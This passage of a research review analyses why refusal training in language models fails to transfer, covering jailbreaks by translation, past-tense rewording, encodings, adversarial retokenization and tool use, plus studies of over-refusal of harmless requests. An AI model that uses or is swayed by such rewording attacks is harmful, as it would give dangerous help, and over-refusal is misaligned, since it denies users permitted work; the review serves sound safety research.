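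In both studies, languages that shared more with English tended to have lower attack success, but sharing did not guarantee that English training would transfer. Each group trained only the English safety components of Gemma-2-9B, using only English examples. Average attack success on AdvBench-x rose from 7.8% to 42.9% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and fell from 3.8% to 1.2% in Miao and colleagues'. Both groups started from the same model, so how much its languages had in common cannot explain the opposite results. They trained different parts of the network with different settings. Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why overlap is insufficient, which is that the two languages' training gradients must agree on the shared components.

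Adding translated examples gave much better results, but the examples often mattered more than the choice of neurons. Zhang and colleagues reduced attack success on AdvBench-x from 30.2% to 0.2% in Llama by training English safety neurons on examples in several languages. Training random neurons on the same examples reduced it to 5.2%. Training random neurons therefore gave 83% of the improvement in Llama, 85% in Gemma and 42% in Qwen3.

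*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* describes an attempt to change the overlap itself by editing a small set of weights so that harmful prompts in other languages would activate safety neurons more like English prompts do. The researchers tested seven small models on 313 harmful prompts per language. Unsafe answers in Bengali fell in all seven, for example from 110 to 65 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Hebrew, they fell in the five Qwen models but rose slightly in both Llama models, from 109 to 115 and from 39 to 46.

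In Qwen2.5-3B, unsafe answers fell by 77% in English, from 61 to 14, but by only 29% in Bengali, from 157 to 112. If increased overlap had caused the improvement, languages with little overlap, such as Bengali, should have improved most relative to their starting point. English cannot become more similar to itself, so the edit must also have made the model more cautious in general.

### What a finished model can show about cause

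Removing a direction or disabling a neuron can show that refusal in a finished model depends on it, but not that overlap between languages caused safety training to generalise, because low overlap may be a result of failed transfer.

Suppose that before safety training, the harmful-minus-harmless difference is (1, 0) in both English and another language, so the overlap is complete. English safety training then adds a refusal component of 3 along the second coordinate, but this component does not appear in the other language, for a reason unrelated to overlap. The differences are now (1, 3) in English and (1, 0) in the other language, with a cosine of 0.32 and a retained component of 10%. A researcher who saw only the finished model might blame the failure on low overlap, although the overlap was complete before training.

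Counts of shared safety neurons have the same problem, because researchers select the neurons by their role in a model that has already had safety training.

One model in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, AfriqueQwen-8B, had further pretraining on African languages but no safety tuning. Prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic formed separate clusters in this model too, away from the harmful English ones, so failed safety training cannot be the only reason for such clusters. But the comparison was a two-dimensional plot fitted to English activations, where any difference between languages could separate the clusters, including differences that don't affect how the model represents harm.

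Measuring overlap before training the model gives better evidence, even if it has already had some safety training. Miao and colleagues found that languages with more pretraining text generally had safety signals more closely aligned with English on the shared pathways, and suggested that languages with less text, such as Nepali, may depend more on examples in their own language. But when they trained Gemma-2-9B without Nepali examples, attack success in Nepali on the MultiJail prompts fell from 13.7% to 2.9%, the largest percentage-point drop among the five held-out languages. The training set included Bengali, a related language, which may have helped. Yet when they held out Bengali and trained on Nepali instead, attack success in Bengali fell only from 13.0% to 7.3%.

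## New wordings and attack styles

Rewording a request within English largely avoids the differences in pretraining data that complicate comparisons between languages. A researcher can also choose how much of the wording to change.

### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. The other is mismatched generalisation, where a model can follow instructions in forms it never learned to refuse, because pretraining covers many more kinds of input than safety training does. For example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered some requests written in a common text encoding that they refused in plain English. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested, including all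 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests.

Wei and colleagues thought that the encoded requests worked because they were far from anything in the safety data. This explanation depends on two distances, because the input must also be close enough to the pretraining data for the model to follow it. A string of random characters is further from the safety prompts than an encoded request, but it contains no request to follow. Harmful compliance therefore need not rise steadily with distance from the safety data, and may fall once the model can no longer understand the input. The explanation also implies that larger models could do worse, because each new ability adds inputs that the safety training may not cover.

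Mismatched generalisation describes a failure after the fact but does not predict which unfamiliar inputs a model will answer. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that attacks a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, but that would not favour either predictor. In the earlier example, harmful prompts lie 2 units on the refusing side of the threshold. If each of two rewordings moves them 1.2 units the other way, refusal falls to 79% after one and 34% after both. The combined prompt is also further from the training data, so distance also predicts less refusal.

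### Past-tense rewording

Putting a request in the past tense is a much smaller change, but it can have a similar effect. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests in the past tense, up to 20 times each. They counted an attack as successful if any version drew a harmful answer, and repeated the experiment with the future tense. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the ten models, as judged by GPT-4.

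| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Allowing twenty attempts exaggerates the contrast, although a single past-tense version succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. The measured rate also depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the past-tense rate was 65% for GPT-4o and only 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

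The past tense worked better than the future tense on all ten models. Both rewordings keep the topic of the request, so a count of changed words would not easily explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more requests about the future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat a question about the past as harmless history. If the first explanation holds, distance could still be the right predictor, but checking it would require the developers' training data.

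Success also varied with the subject of the request. For most models it was nearly complete on malware and fraud, and consistently lower on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on the last three subjects contain more telltale words. If so, refusal depends partly on individual words, and models tend to keep refusing when a reworded request still contains them.

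They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal and mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 other requests. When refusals made up 2% of the data, attack success fell from 74% to 24%, and at 5% it fell to zero. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests about similar topics rose from 3% to 6% when refusals made up 2% of the data, to 22% at 5%, and to 61% at 30%.

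This experiment is closer to the setting of Tahir and colleagues' theorem than to zero-shot transfer, because the model trained on labelled examples of the target. The refusals carried over to requests outside the training set, so the model probably already represented harm in past-tense questions and only needed to learn to connect it to refusal. However, a model that refused every question about the past would also have an attack success rate of zero, so a stricter test would include harmless questions about history.

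*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) used the same recipe, a mixture with 5% past-tense refusals, with uneven results. Attack success fell from 42% to 21% in Llama-3.1-8B but only from 51% to 47% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-9B it fell from 38% to zero, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 72% to 43%.

### Whether the activations differ

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the failure in two ways. They write that past-tense requests lie outside the distribution of the refusal examples, which is an explanation based on distance. They also suggest that different languages share internal representations while different tenses need distinct ones, which is an explanation based on overlap. They did not measure either the distance or the overlap.

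The past-tense study also has weaker evidence than it implies for its claim that refusal training transfers better across languages than across tenses. It cites Li and colleagues for the transfer across languages, but they trained models to avoid toxic continuations, not to refuse requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues provide better support, since training on English refusals alone stopped most attacks in 11 other European languages. A translated request generally shares fewer words with the original than a past-tense version does, so distance between texts would predict better transfer across tenses. However, Krasnodębska and colleagues used different models and attacks from the past-tense study, and only the past-tense attack had 20 attempts at each request.

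Park and colleagues looked for tense inside four open models and found attention heads, which are units in the attention layers, that mattered when past-tense attacks succeeded but not when they failed. In Llama, a probe on one of these heads could tell past from present tense with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Silencing the heads lowered attack success by 4 to 13 percentage points across the models, compared with about 1 or 2 points for random heads. The heads therefore contribute to the attacks' success, but in Llama more than two-thirds of that success remained after they were silenced.

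Testing for overlap would require comparing the harmful-minus-harmless difference for past-tense prompts with the same difference for present-tense prompts. A tense probe cannot settle the question, because a model has to represent tense to understand a sentence. If much of the present-tense difference remains in the past tense, that would suggest a misplaced refusal threshold, whereas if little remains, that would suggest a missing refusal signal. The threshold explanation would fit the rise in over-refusal after training on past-tense examples, because lowering the threshold for all prompts would make the model refuse more harmless requests as well as the attacks.

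Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring the relevant difference. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* varied only the harmless context around a fixed attack. Attack success was related to the average position of the activations along a refusal-related direction. The overlap view predicts this, but the researchers learned the direction from attack outcomes, so some relation was to be expected.

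*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared prompts that put the same content in different forms. In 13 selected cases, the model refused one form but not the others. Intervening on the difference in activations between the refused form and another restored refusal in 12 of these cases, which is evidence that the difference affects the decision. But the intervention moves the activation back towards that of a refused prompt, so it should restore refusal if the decision depends on the layer being changed. The difference may also include much that is unrelated to harm.

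### The same text in different tokens

A model normally receives a given text as the same sequence of tokens every time, but its vocabulary allows many other ways of splitting the same characters, which pretraining does not use. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) used such splits to study refusal. Because the characters don't change, the right response stays the same and any distance between the two texts is zero. The divergence between the token sequences can still be very large, so what distance predicts here depends on whether it is measured over characters or tokens.

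OLMo-2-7B, an open chat model, gave no harmful answers when the test requests were split into tokens in the usual way. When the requests were split randomly, adding 21 to 40 tokens, 22.8% of attempts produced a harmful answer. When an attacker searched for a split that would produce one, 40.0% of 200 requests led to a harmful answer.

Wolf and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts using activations at the last token, which Zhao and colleagues had found mainly reflect refusal. The probe correctly classified all 63 held-out harmful prompts with the usual tokens, 38 with random splits and 20 with the attacker's splits. A second probe, for the topic of the request, lost no more accuracy under the attack than under random splitting. So the attack damaged the refusal signal more than random splitting did, although the two changes were the same size measured in added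 tokens. This is similar to the earlier example, in which equal shifts in different directions had different effects.

The mechanism that produces refusals still worked. Wolf and colleagues took the 80 attacks that had succeeded and added the refusal direction to the activations. The model then refused 79% of the requests and gave harmful answers to 5%. Adding a random direction of the same length left 92.5% of the answers harmful.

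They next trained models to treat the different splits alike. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and gave it each prompt in its usual tokens, while the model in training received the same prompt under other splits. One version of the training matched the two models' output probabilities. Another matched their activations at the last prompt token, by minimising

$$D = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S}\frac{\|h_\ell^{\text{new}}(t') - h_\ell^{\text{old}}(t)\|^2}{\|h_\ell^{\text{old}}(t)\|^2}$$

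where *t* is the usual token sequence, *t*′ is another split of the same text, and *S* is the set of layers. Neither version used any labels or written refusals.

| Training on alternative splits | Attack success | Harmful prompts the probe got right under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 20 of 63 |
| Outputs matched, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 21 of 63 |
| Outputs matched, harmful and harmless prompts | 2.0% | 58 of 63 |
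| Activations matched, harmful and harmless prompts | 3.8% | 62 of 63 |

The models did refuse when the training restored the refusal signal. General caution cannot explain the gain, since the models in the last two rows refused about as many safe prompts as the original did (6.8% and 6.4%, against 6.5%). Exposure to harmful prompts alone cannot explain it either, since similar training on the same mixture in its usual tokens left attack success at 32.5%.

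The second row is the most useful for comparing overlap with distance. Training on harmless prompts alone removed about three-quarters of the distance between the final-layer activations of harmful prompts under the two kinds of split. Yet the probe did no better under attack, and the model was nearly as easy to attack as the control. Suppose a new split moves an activation 8 units in directions irrelevant to refusal and 2 units against refusal, a total distance of about 8.2 units. Training that removed only the irrelevant part would cut the distance by 76% but leave the 2-unit shift against refusal unchanged.

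Total distance between activations was therefore a poor guide here, while the prompts' position along the original refusal signal was a good one. This comparison is limited because it covers only one model. The distance may also come from random splits, whereas the other two figures come from splits the attacker chose separately for each model. The activation-matching objective is itself a distance, so driving it close to zero would be consistent with both views.

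One result does favour distance, because training on small changes gave weaker protection against larger ones. Attack success was 16.5% after training on splits that added few tokens, compared with 2.0% after training on splits that more than tripled the number of tokens.

### Protection against other attacks

Training against one type of attack can leave a model open to another. R2D2 had gone through adversarial training against suffixes found by automated search, yet past-tense rewording succeeded on 98% of requests. R2D2 also answered 23% of direct requests, so its refusals were weak even without an attack. GPT-4o is a clearer case, because it resisted a known suffix attack much better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo but past-tense rewording somewhat worse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested both attacks, with Llama-3 70B as the judge. Suffixes that other researchers had optimised on an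 older model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

Park and colleagues report a more favourable result. They first train a rescaling of the tense-related heads' outputs that makes the model refuse past-tense attacks, then fine-tune the model on past-tense refusals with the rescaling in place, and finally remove the rescaling. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 42% to 8% for past-tense attacks, from 15% to 1% for a suffix attack, and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, another type of attack.

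But the same model refused 67% of harmless lookalike prompts, up from 29%, so its resistance could come from general caution instead of shared features. A researcher could test this by comparing the model with an equally cautious one trained without past-tense examples.

The retokenization experiments are more informative because refusal of safe prompts hardly changed in OLMo. Random misspellings raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from zero to 19.5%. The two models trained on mixed prompts stayed at or below 1%, although their training contained no misspellings. The model trained on harmless prompts alone reached 26.5%, higher than the original model's rate. Misspelling, like retokenization, changes how a text splits into tokens, so both may disturb the same features.

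Transfer to suffix attacks depended on the training objective. In OLMo and Gemma 3, matching outputs raised the success rate of one such attack, while matching activations at the last prompt token lowered it. Both objectives used the same mixture of prompts, so the distance between those prompts and the attack cannot explain the opposite results. Activation matching did better on this attack in all three models, but in the two smaller ones it reduced accuracy on ordinary benchmarks more than output matching did.

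Wolf and colleagues also tested how many harmful prompts the training needs, using Llama-3.2-3B. With output matching, cutting the prompts from 320 to 40 raised the success of the retokenization attack from 2.2% to 6.0%. Adding more splits of those 40 prompts to keep the amount of data constant raised it to 20.6%, so more versions of the same requests did not replace new ones. The model trained on these extra splits was more vulnerable than the untrained model to harmful requests from a different collection (39.9% against 32.4%). A version of activation matching that also covered the reply gave 1.3% with 320 prompts and 1.3% to 1.8% with 40. Each setting had only one training run, but the results suggest that training on a few prompts can work well if it acts on the right representations.

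### Reasoning about the rules

A model that reasons before answering can also handle an unfamiliar form by translating it into a familiar one. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models for safety. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, then put the relevant safety rules in its prompts and collected answers in which the model reasoned about them. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model on those answers with the rules removed from the prompts, so that it learned both the rules and how to apply them. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the rules.

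In a published example, o1 receives a harmful request in a simple cipher, decodes it in its reasoning, compares it with the rules and refuses. Decoding puts the request into plain English in the model's own text, so refusal can depend on familiar words and features. If it does, the distance between the original prompt and the safety data would matter much less than whether the model can decode the prompt.

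OpenAI states that the method generalises strongly to safety scenarios outside the training distribution, but its announcement gives no separate results for untrained languages or encodings. One example cannot show how often the model succeeds or whether its training included ciphers.

A past-tense question needs no decoding. In successful attacks on o1-preview, the reasoning summaries included an acknowledgement that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical. This looks more like a failure to act on recognised harm than a failure to recognise it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that many of the answers were too generic to help an attacker much.

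For safety fine-tuning to generalise to a new language, the model's reasoning may need to transfer too. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes an experiment that extended a set of about 1,000 safety examples to several languages, using a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. Translating the written reasoning as well as the prompts made an important difference to safety across languages. A distance computed from the prompts alone would miss this effect. The experiment is small, so it is only weak evidence about larger models.

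### The same data, different failures

Nearly all of these experiments tested one trained copy of each model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether a second copy, trained on the same data, would fail on the same prompts. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion weights, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models differed in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

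They sampled 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For every pair of models, they then correlated how often each prompt avoided a refusal, correcting for the noise of sampling only 20 replies.

| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data and safety data | 0.811 |
| Safety data only | 0.779 |

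A new pretraining run changed which prompts worked far more than a new order of safety examples did. Repeating a run from the same seed made the results only slightly more similar. On one dataset, such reruns correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety data with other public examples for three base models. The gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only the data barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178.

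When two models are trained on the same pretraining text and safety examples and tested on the same prompts, a divergence computed from the data alone is identical for both. Even a better estimate of that divergence cannot explain why one model refuses a prompt that the other answers.

Distance from the safety data could still explain much of the pattern, because all 150 models learned from the same safety data. Suppose a model's failure rate on each prompt is the sum of a part common to all runs on the same data and an independent part specific to the run. The correlation between two runs is then the share of the variation that comes from the common part. A perfect predictor based only on the data could account for up to 81% of the variation between prompts, and the particular pretraining run for about 17%. Even models with different pretraining data shared 78% of the variation.

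Some of this agreement is trivial, because any model tends to refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest attacks. Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and each request on 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 91 attack templates with a harmful request. The gap in agreement between models that share a run and models that share only the data then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. By the same reasoning, the run accounts for about half of what makes a particular template work on a particular request.

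The data matter more for how often a model fails overall. The choice of pretraining dataset explained 49% of the variation in average failure rates, though with a wide interval of 12% to 70%. The pretraining run explained 32%, and the order of the safety examples explained the remaining 19%. A data-based distance might therefore predict a model's average failure rate better than it predicts which prompts the model fails on.

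These results also limit what a ranking of attack styles on one model can show. The most successful template stayed the same in 67% of pairs after new safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, a second run on the same data reversed the order about a quarter of the time. The advantage of the past tense over the future tense is more reliable, since it appeared in all ten models.

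Feature overlap depends on the trained weights, so it can differ between runs on identical data. Distances between activations can differ too, so the argument from identical data counts only against distances computed on the data. That argument also doesn't establish whether differences in overlap cause the differences in refusal. A researcher could test this by measuring overlap between plain and attacked prompts in each of the 75 base models before safety training. If overlap matters, then among models trained on the same data, those with more overlap should refuse more of the attacked prompts after safety training. Any distance computed on the data would be the same for all the models in such a comparison. The models are public, although at 1 billion weights they are far smaller than the chat models most people use.

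## New subjects, new task settings and over-refusal

A reworded request keeps the same subject and calls for the same kind of reply. But users also ask about harms that the safety data barely covers, and developers give models tools to carry out requests instead of only describing how. Safety fine-tuning can fail to make the model refuse harmful requests in these cases, and it can also make the model refuse harmless requests that the developer wanted it to answer.

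### Harm categories with little training data

A researcher could test which subjects refusal transfers between by training one copy of a model on each harm category and testing every copy on all the others, as Krasnodębska and colleagues did with languages. Existing experiments are less controlled. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used DPO to restore refusal in versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 that had lost it, then tested them on three other sets of harmful prompts. After training, the models answered 29.7% of harmful prompts in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, and 16.5% in the better-covered categories. Either distributional distance or shared features could explain this gap, but so could differences in how hard each kind of harm is to recognise.

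Kumar and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the test prompts from the training prompts, which is how Ben-David and colleagues estimated divergence. Its AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, so by this measure the two sets of prompts were almost as far apart as possible. Yet safety training cut the rate of harmful answers on the three test sets from 85% to 23.5% on average, with almost no over-refusal. The classifier may have relied on differences in phrasing that don't affect refusal.

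The results also varied between models trained and tested on the same prompts. On AdvBench, one of the three test sets, Yi-1.5 answered 2.1% of harmful prompts and Qwen3 answered 45.9%. Distance between texts can't explain this difference. It also can't explain why a staged version of DPO, which presented the same examples from easy to hard, lowered the overall average to 9.9%. This version cut harmful answers by about three-quarters in both the rare and the common categories.

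*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) comes closer to holding out a category, because some of its models were trained only on "local" harms, which depend on a particular culture, or only on "global" harms. Training on local harms alone usually helped most with local harms, but it also gave one model its lowest rate of harmful answers, a relative reduction of 71.1%. The comparison has only two broad categories, which is too few to test whether similarity predicts transfer.

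Released models' safety scores also vary by subject. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of one test and below 70 in three others, and interprets such gaps as overfitting to the training data. But the gaps could also arise because a developer chose a more permissive policy for some subjects, and scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

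Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, give a reason to expect some transfer between categories. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation and the same request for heirloom tomatoes. They computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction for each of 11 categories and a general direction for all categories combined. Subtracting a category direction's projection onto the general direction leaves the part specific to that category.

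Suppose the differences for two categories each have a component of 4 along the general direction and a remainder of length 3, with the two remainders at right angles to each other. In the one-step model of refusal training, training on the first category then gives the second 16/25, or 64%, of the first's gain, so training would transfer partially even between unrelated subjects.

Park and colleagues did not train models to test this, but they added the remainders to activations on harmless prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence increased the share of prompts that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity increased the share judged harmful by only 5.1 points, but made the model refuse 7.1% of the prompts. Overlap in what a model judges harmful may therefore be a poor predictor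 of overlap in what it refuses.

The cosine similarity at one layer can also understate what two categories share. Each remainder is at a right angle to general harm at the layer where the researchers added it, but most remainders increased alignment with general harm in later layers more than random directions did.

The form of the reply can affect refusal more than the subject does. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tracks how a model's answer to hazardous multiple-choice questions develops across its layers. The probability of the correct letter jumps in the middle layers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, even though refusal rates for open-ended questions differ widely between the three subjects.

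### The same request with tools

An agent can reply with a structured call that a program executes, such as a bank transfer or a database query. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with the tools needed to carry them out. The table shows how often each model refused in three settings: in ordinary chat, with tools visible but an instruction to reply in prose, and with an instruction to call a tool. The last column compares the harmful-minus-harmless directions in the chat and tool-call settings.

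| Model | Chat | Tools visible | Told to call a tool | Cosine, chat and tool directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% | 0.61 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% | 0.26 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% | 0.25 |
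| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% | 0.71 |

A system prompt that encouraged tool use had little effect when no tools were present. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the final drop. A judge scored the chat replies and a program checked the tool calls, but this difference is unlikely to explain drops as large as those of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models tools and measured how often each made an unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat. The rate ranged from 10% for Command-R-7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command-R's rate was low because it rarely called tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

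*Mind the GAP* (2026) found that six frontier commercial models attempted forbidden tool calls for requests they refused in text, including in 219 cases where the system prompt stressed safety. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models refused less often on four benchmarks once they had access to external information, occasionally as rarely as "uncensored" models, whose weights have been edited to suppress refusal. *SafeArena* (2025) reported large differences between web agents in early 2025, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing 57.6% of harmful tasks and Qwen-2-VL-72B refusing hardly any.

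### Why tools weaken refusal

In the experiments by Rodríguez and colleagues, most of the information about harm survived when tools were present. This is some evidence against the possible explanation that the features behind refusal are missing in that setting. The direction from chat prompts separated harmful from harmless tool prompts with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 on chat prompts. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar result in three code-writing models. After harmful fine-tuning, probes still detected harm with an AUC above 0.97, but at least 97% of attacks succeeded.

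However, the directions did rotate between settings. The cosines in the table are far below those between two halves of the data from one setting (0.94 to 0.99), so sampling noise can't explain the rotation. In all seven models that allowed the comparison, disabling the neurons most specific to one setting weakened the harm signal in that setting more than disabling the neurons most specific to the other did. The models therefore use only partly the same mechanism in the two settings.

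Yet the amount of rotation doesn't predict how much refusal a model loses. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B both have a cosine of 0.22, but Llama lost 90% of its refusals and Gemma lost 29%. The rank correlation between cosine and the relative drop is about zero across the eight models, and 0.1 across five models in the data from Gupta and colleagues. The overlap view predicts a clearly negative correlation. However, these are small samples of models with different training, and cosine ignores the length of the harmful-minus-harmless difference, so the results are stronger evidence against cosine than against overlap in general. Text distance can't rank the models in the table either, because they all received the same requests and tools.

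A misplaced threshold fits the data better. Rodríguez and colleagues compared chat and tool prompts with the same projection onto the harm direction and found that models needed a stronger harm signal to refuse when they had tools. Among the third of requests with the weakest signal, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. On prompts that Llama-3.1-70B refused in both settings, an automated search for adversarial text also broke every tool refusal within 40 steps but none of the chat refusals.

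Gupta and colleagues found that, within each model, prompts with a weaker refusal signal were more likely to lead to an unsafe tool call (AUC 0.76 to 0.86). But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models. In Gemma 3 it prevented 90%, almost entirely by stopping the model from calling any tool. Removing the direction they used made Qwen3 and Gemma 3 refuse more in chat, not less, so it can't be the ordinary refusal direction in those two models. The failure to restore refusal there is therefore weak evidence about whether the ordinary direction still works. The Command-R result, where the intervention prevented 34% of unsafe calls, is more informative because that model's direction passed the standard checks.

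Changing the system prompt is a simpler intervention that doesn't change the weights. With a neutral prompt, Gemma 3 made unsafe tool calls on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat. With one that stressed safety, it did so on 3%. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 63% and 39%. The models must therefore already have at least some of the features needed to refuse tool requests.

The threshold probably depends on training. Safety data consists mostly of text conversations, while training on tool use rewards completed calls. Rodríguez and colleagues could not determine which stage of training caused the gap. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines the effect of adding a missing task to safety training, in this case locating objects in pictures. Qwen3-VL at first refused between 0% and 33% of harmful requests in this form, depending on the harm category. After safety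 training that included the task, refusal rose to about 86% or more in every category. Because the training used examples of the target task, the result doesn't show how well either predictor would forecast zero-shot transfer.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

If shared features carry refusal to new harmful prompts, they should also carry it to harmless prompts with the same features. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing only the harmful part of each training prompt. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for accessing the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They also reworded the harmless versions to resemble the originals less and less.

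Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training on a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts, it refused 71.4%, though the rate fell to 45.4% for the loosest rewording. Both distance and overlap predict this decline, because the loosest versions also drop many of the original details. Xue and colleagues found that the activations of refused prompts were closer to those of the harmless versions than the activations of answered prompts were. Their similarity score covers every direction in the activations, so it doesn't separate the two views either.

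In a more revealing experiment aimed at reducing over-refusal, they trained the model to refuse the same harmful prompts but varied the harmless data, using either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 examples based on the harmless versions.

| Llama 3 result | Before safety training | With general instructions | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
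| Harmless OR-Bench lookalikes refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SorryBench prompts answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The one-step model explains why matched examples help. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents harm and the second represents wording typical of harmful requests. If harmful prompts average (3, 4) and general instructions average (0, 0), training moves the weights along (3, 4). A harmless prompt with similar wording, at (0, 4), then gains 16 points of refusal score for every 25 that a harmful prompt gains. If the harmless training data is matched and averages (0, 4) instead, the weights move along (3, 0). The harmless prompt then gains nothing and the harmful prompt gains only 9, which would also explain why the trained model answered slightly more harmful prompts.

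It is harder to explain why the model refused 96% of the maths problems. They share little with harmful requests, so neither a short distance nor shared harm features should have caused the refusals. Perhaps the model learned to refuse anything that didn't resemble the general instructions. The matched examples would have prevented it from learning that rule.

Over-refusal also affects professionals whose legitimate work involves dangerous subjects. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports refusal rates of 43.8% for requests to harden systems against attack and 34.3% for malware analysis, but no refusals for log analysis. Closeness in meaning to harmful content predicted these refusals better than keywords did. This favours learned representations over word counts, but it doesn't separate shared features from distributional distance, because closeness in meaning is itself a distance.

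*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports a case in which overlap between the activations for harmless and hazardous questions did not determine whether the model refused the harmless ones. On a plot of the activations, 43% of a set of harmless virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous biology questions. Ordinary refusal training made the model refuse the overlapping virology questions. A second method trained the model to answer the hazardous questions when a special marker was present and refuse them otherwise. With this method, the model answered overlapping virology questions that it had refused after ordinary training. Both methods used the same hazardous questions, so the difference came from what the model had to learn about them.

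### Separating the activations

Falsely refused prompts have activations similar to those of harmful prompts on some measures but not on others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes to separate harmful from ordinary prompts in three models. The probes classified falsely refused prompts much as they did harmful ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. A model refused 59% of alarming-sounding harmless prompts, although a harm probe gave them a score of only 0.23 out of 1. Zhang and colleagues' probes could have learned to recognise sensitive topics rather than harm, because their harmless examples were everyday instructions.

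The choice of layer may also matter. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plots activations from Llama 2, in which harmful and falsely refused prompts are distinct at layer 13 but increasingly overlap in deeper layers. This would fit a model that represents the two kinds of prompt differently in its middle layers and then produces the same refusal signal for both.

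Chen and colleagues also measured how training on harmful prompts affects harmless ones. Let *m* be the log probability of a refusal to a harmless prompt minus that of a helpful answer. A small training step on harmful prompts changes it by approximately

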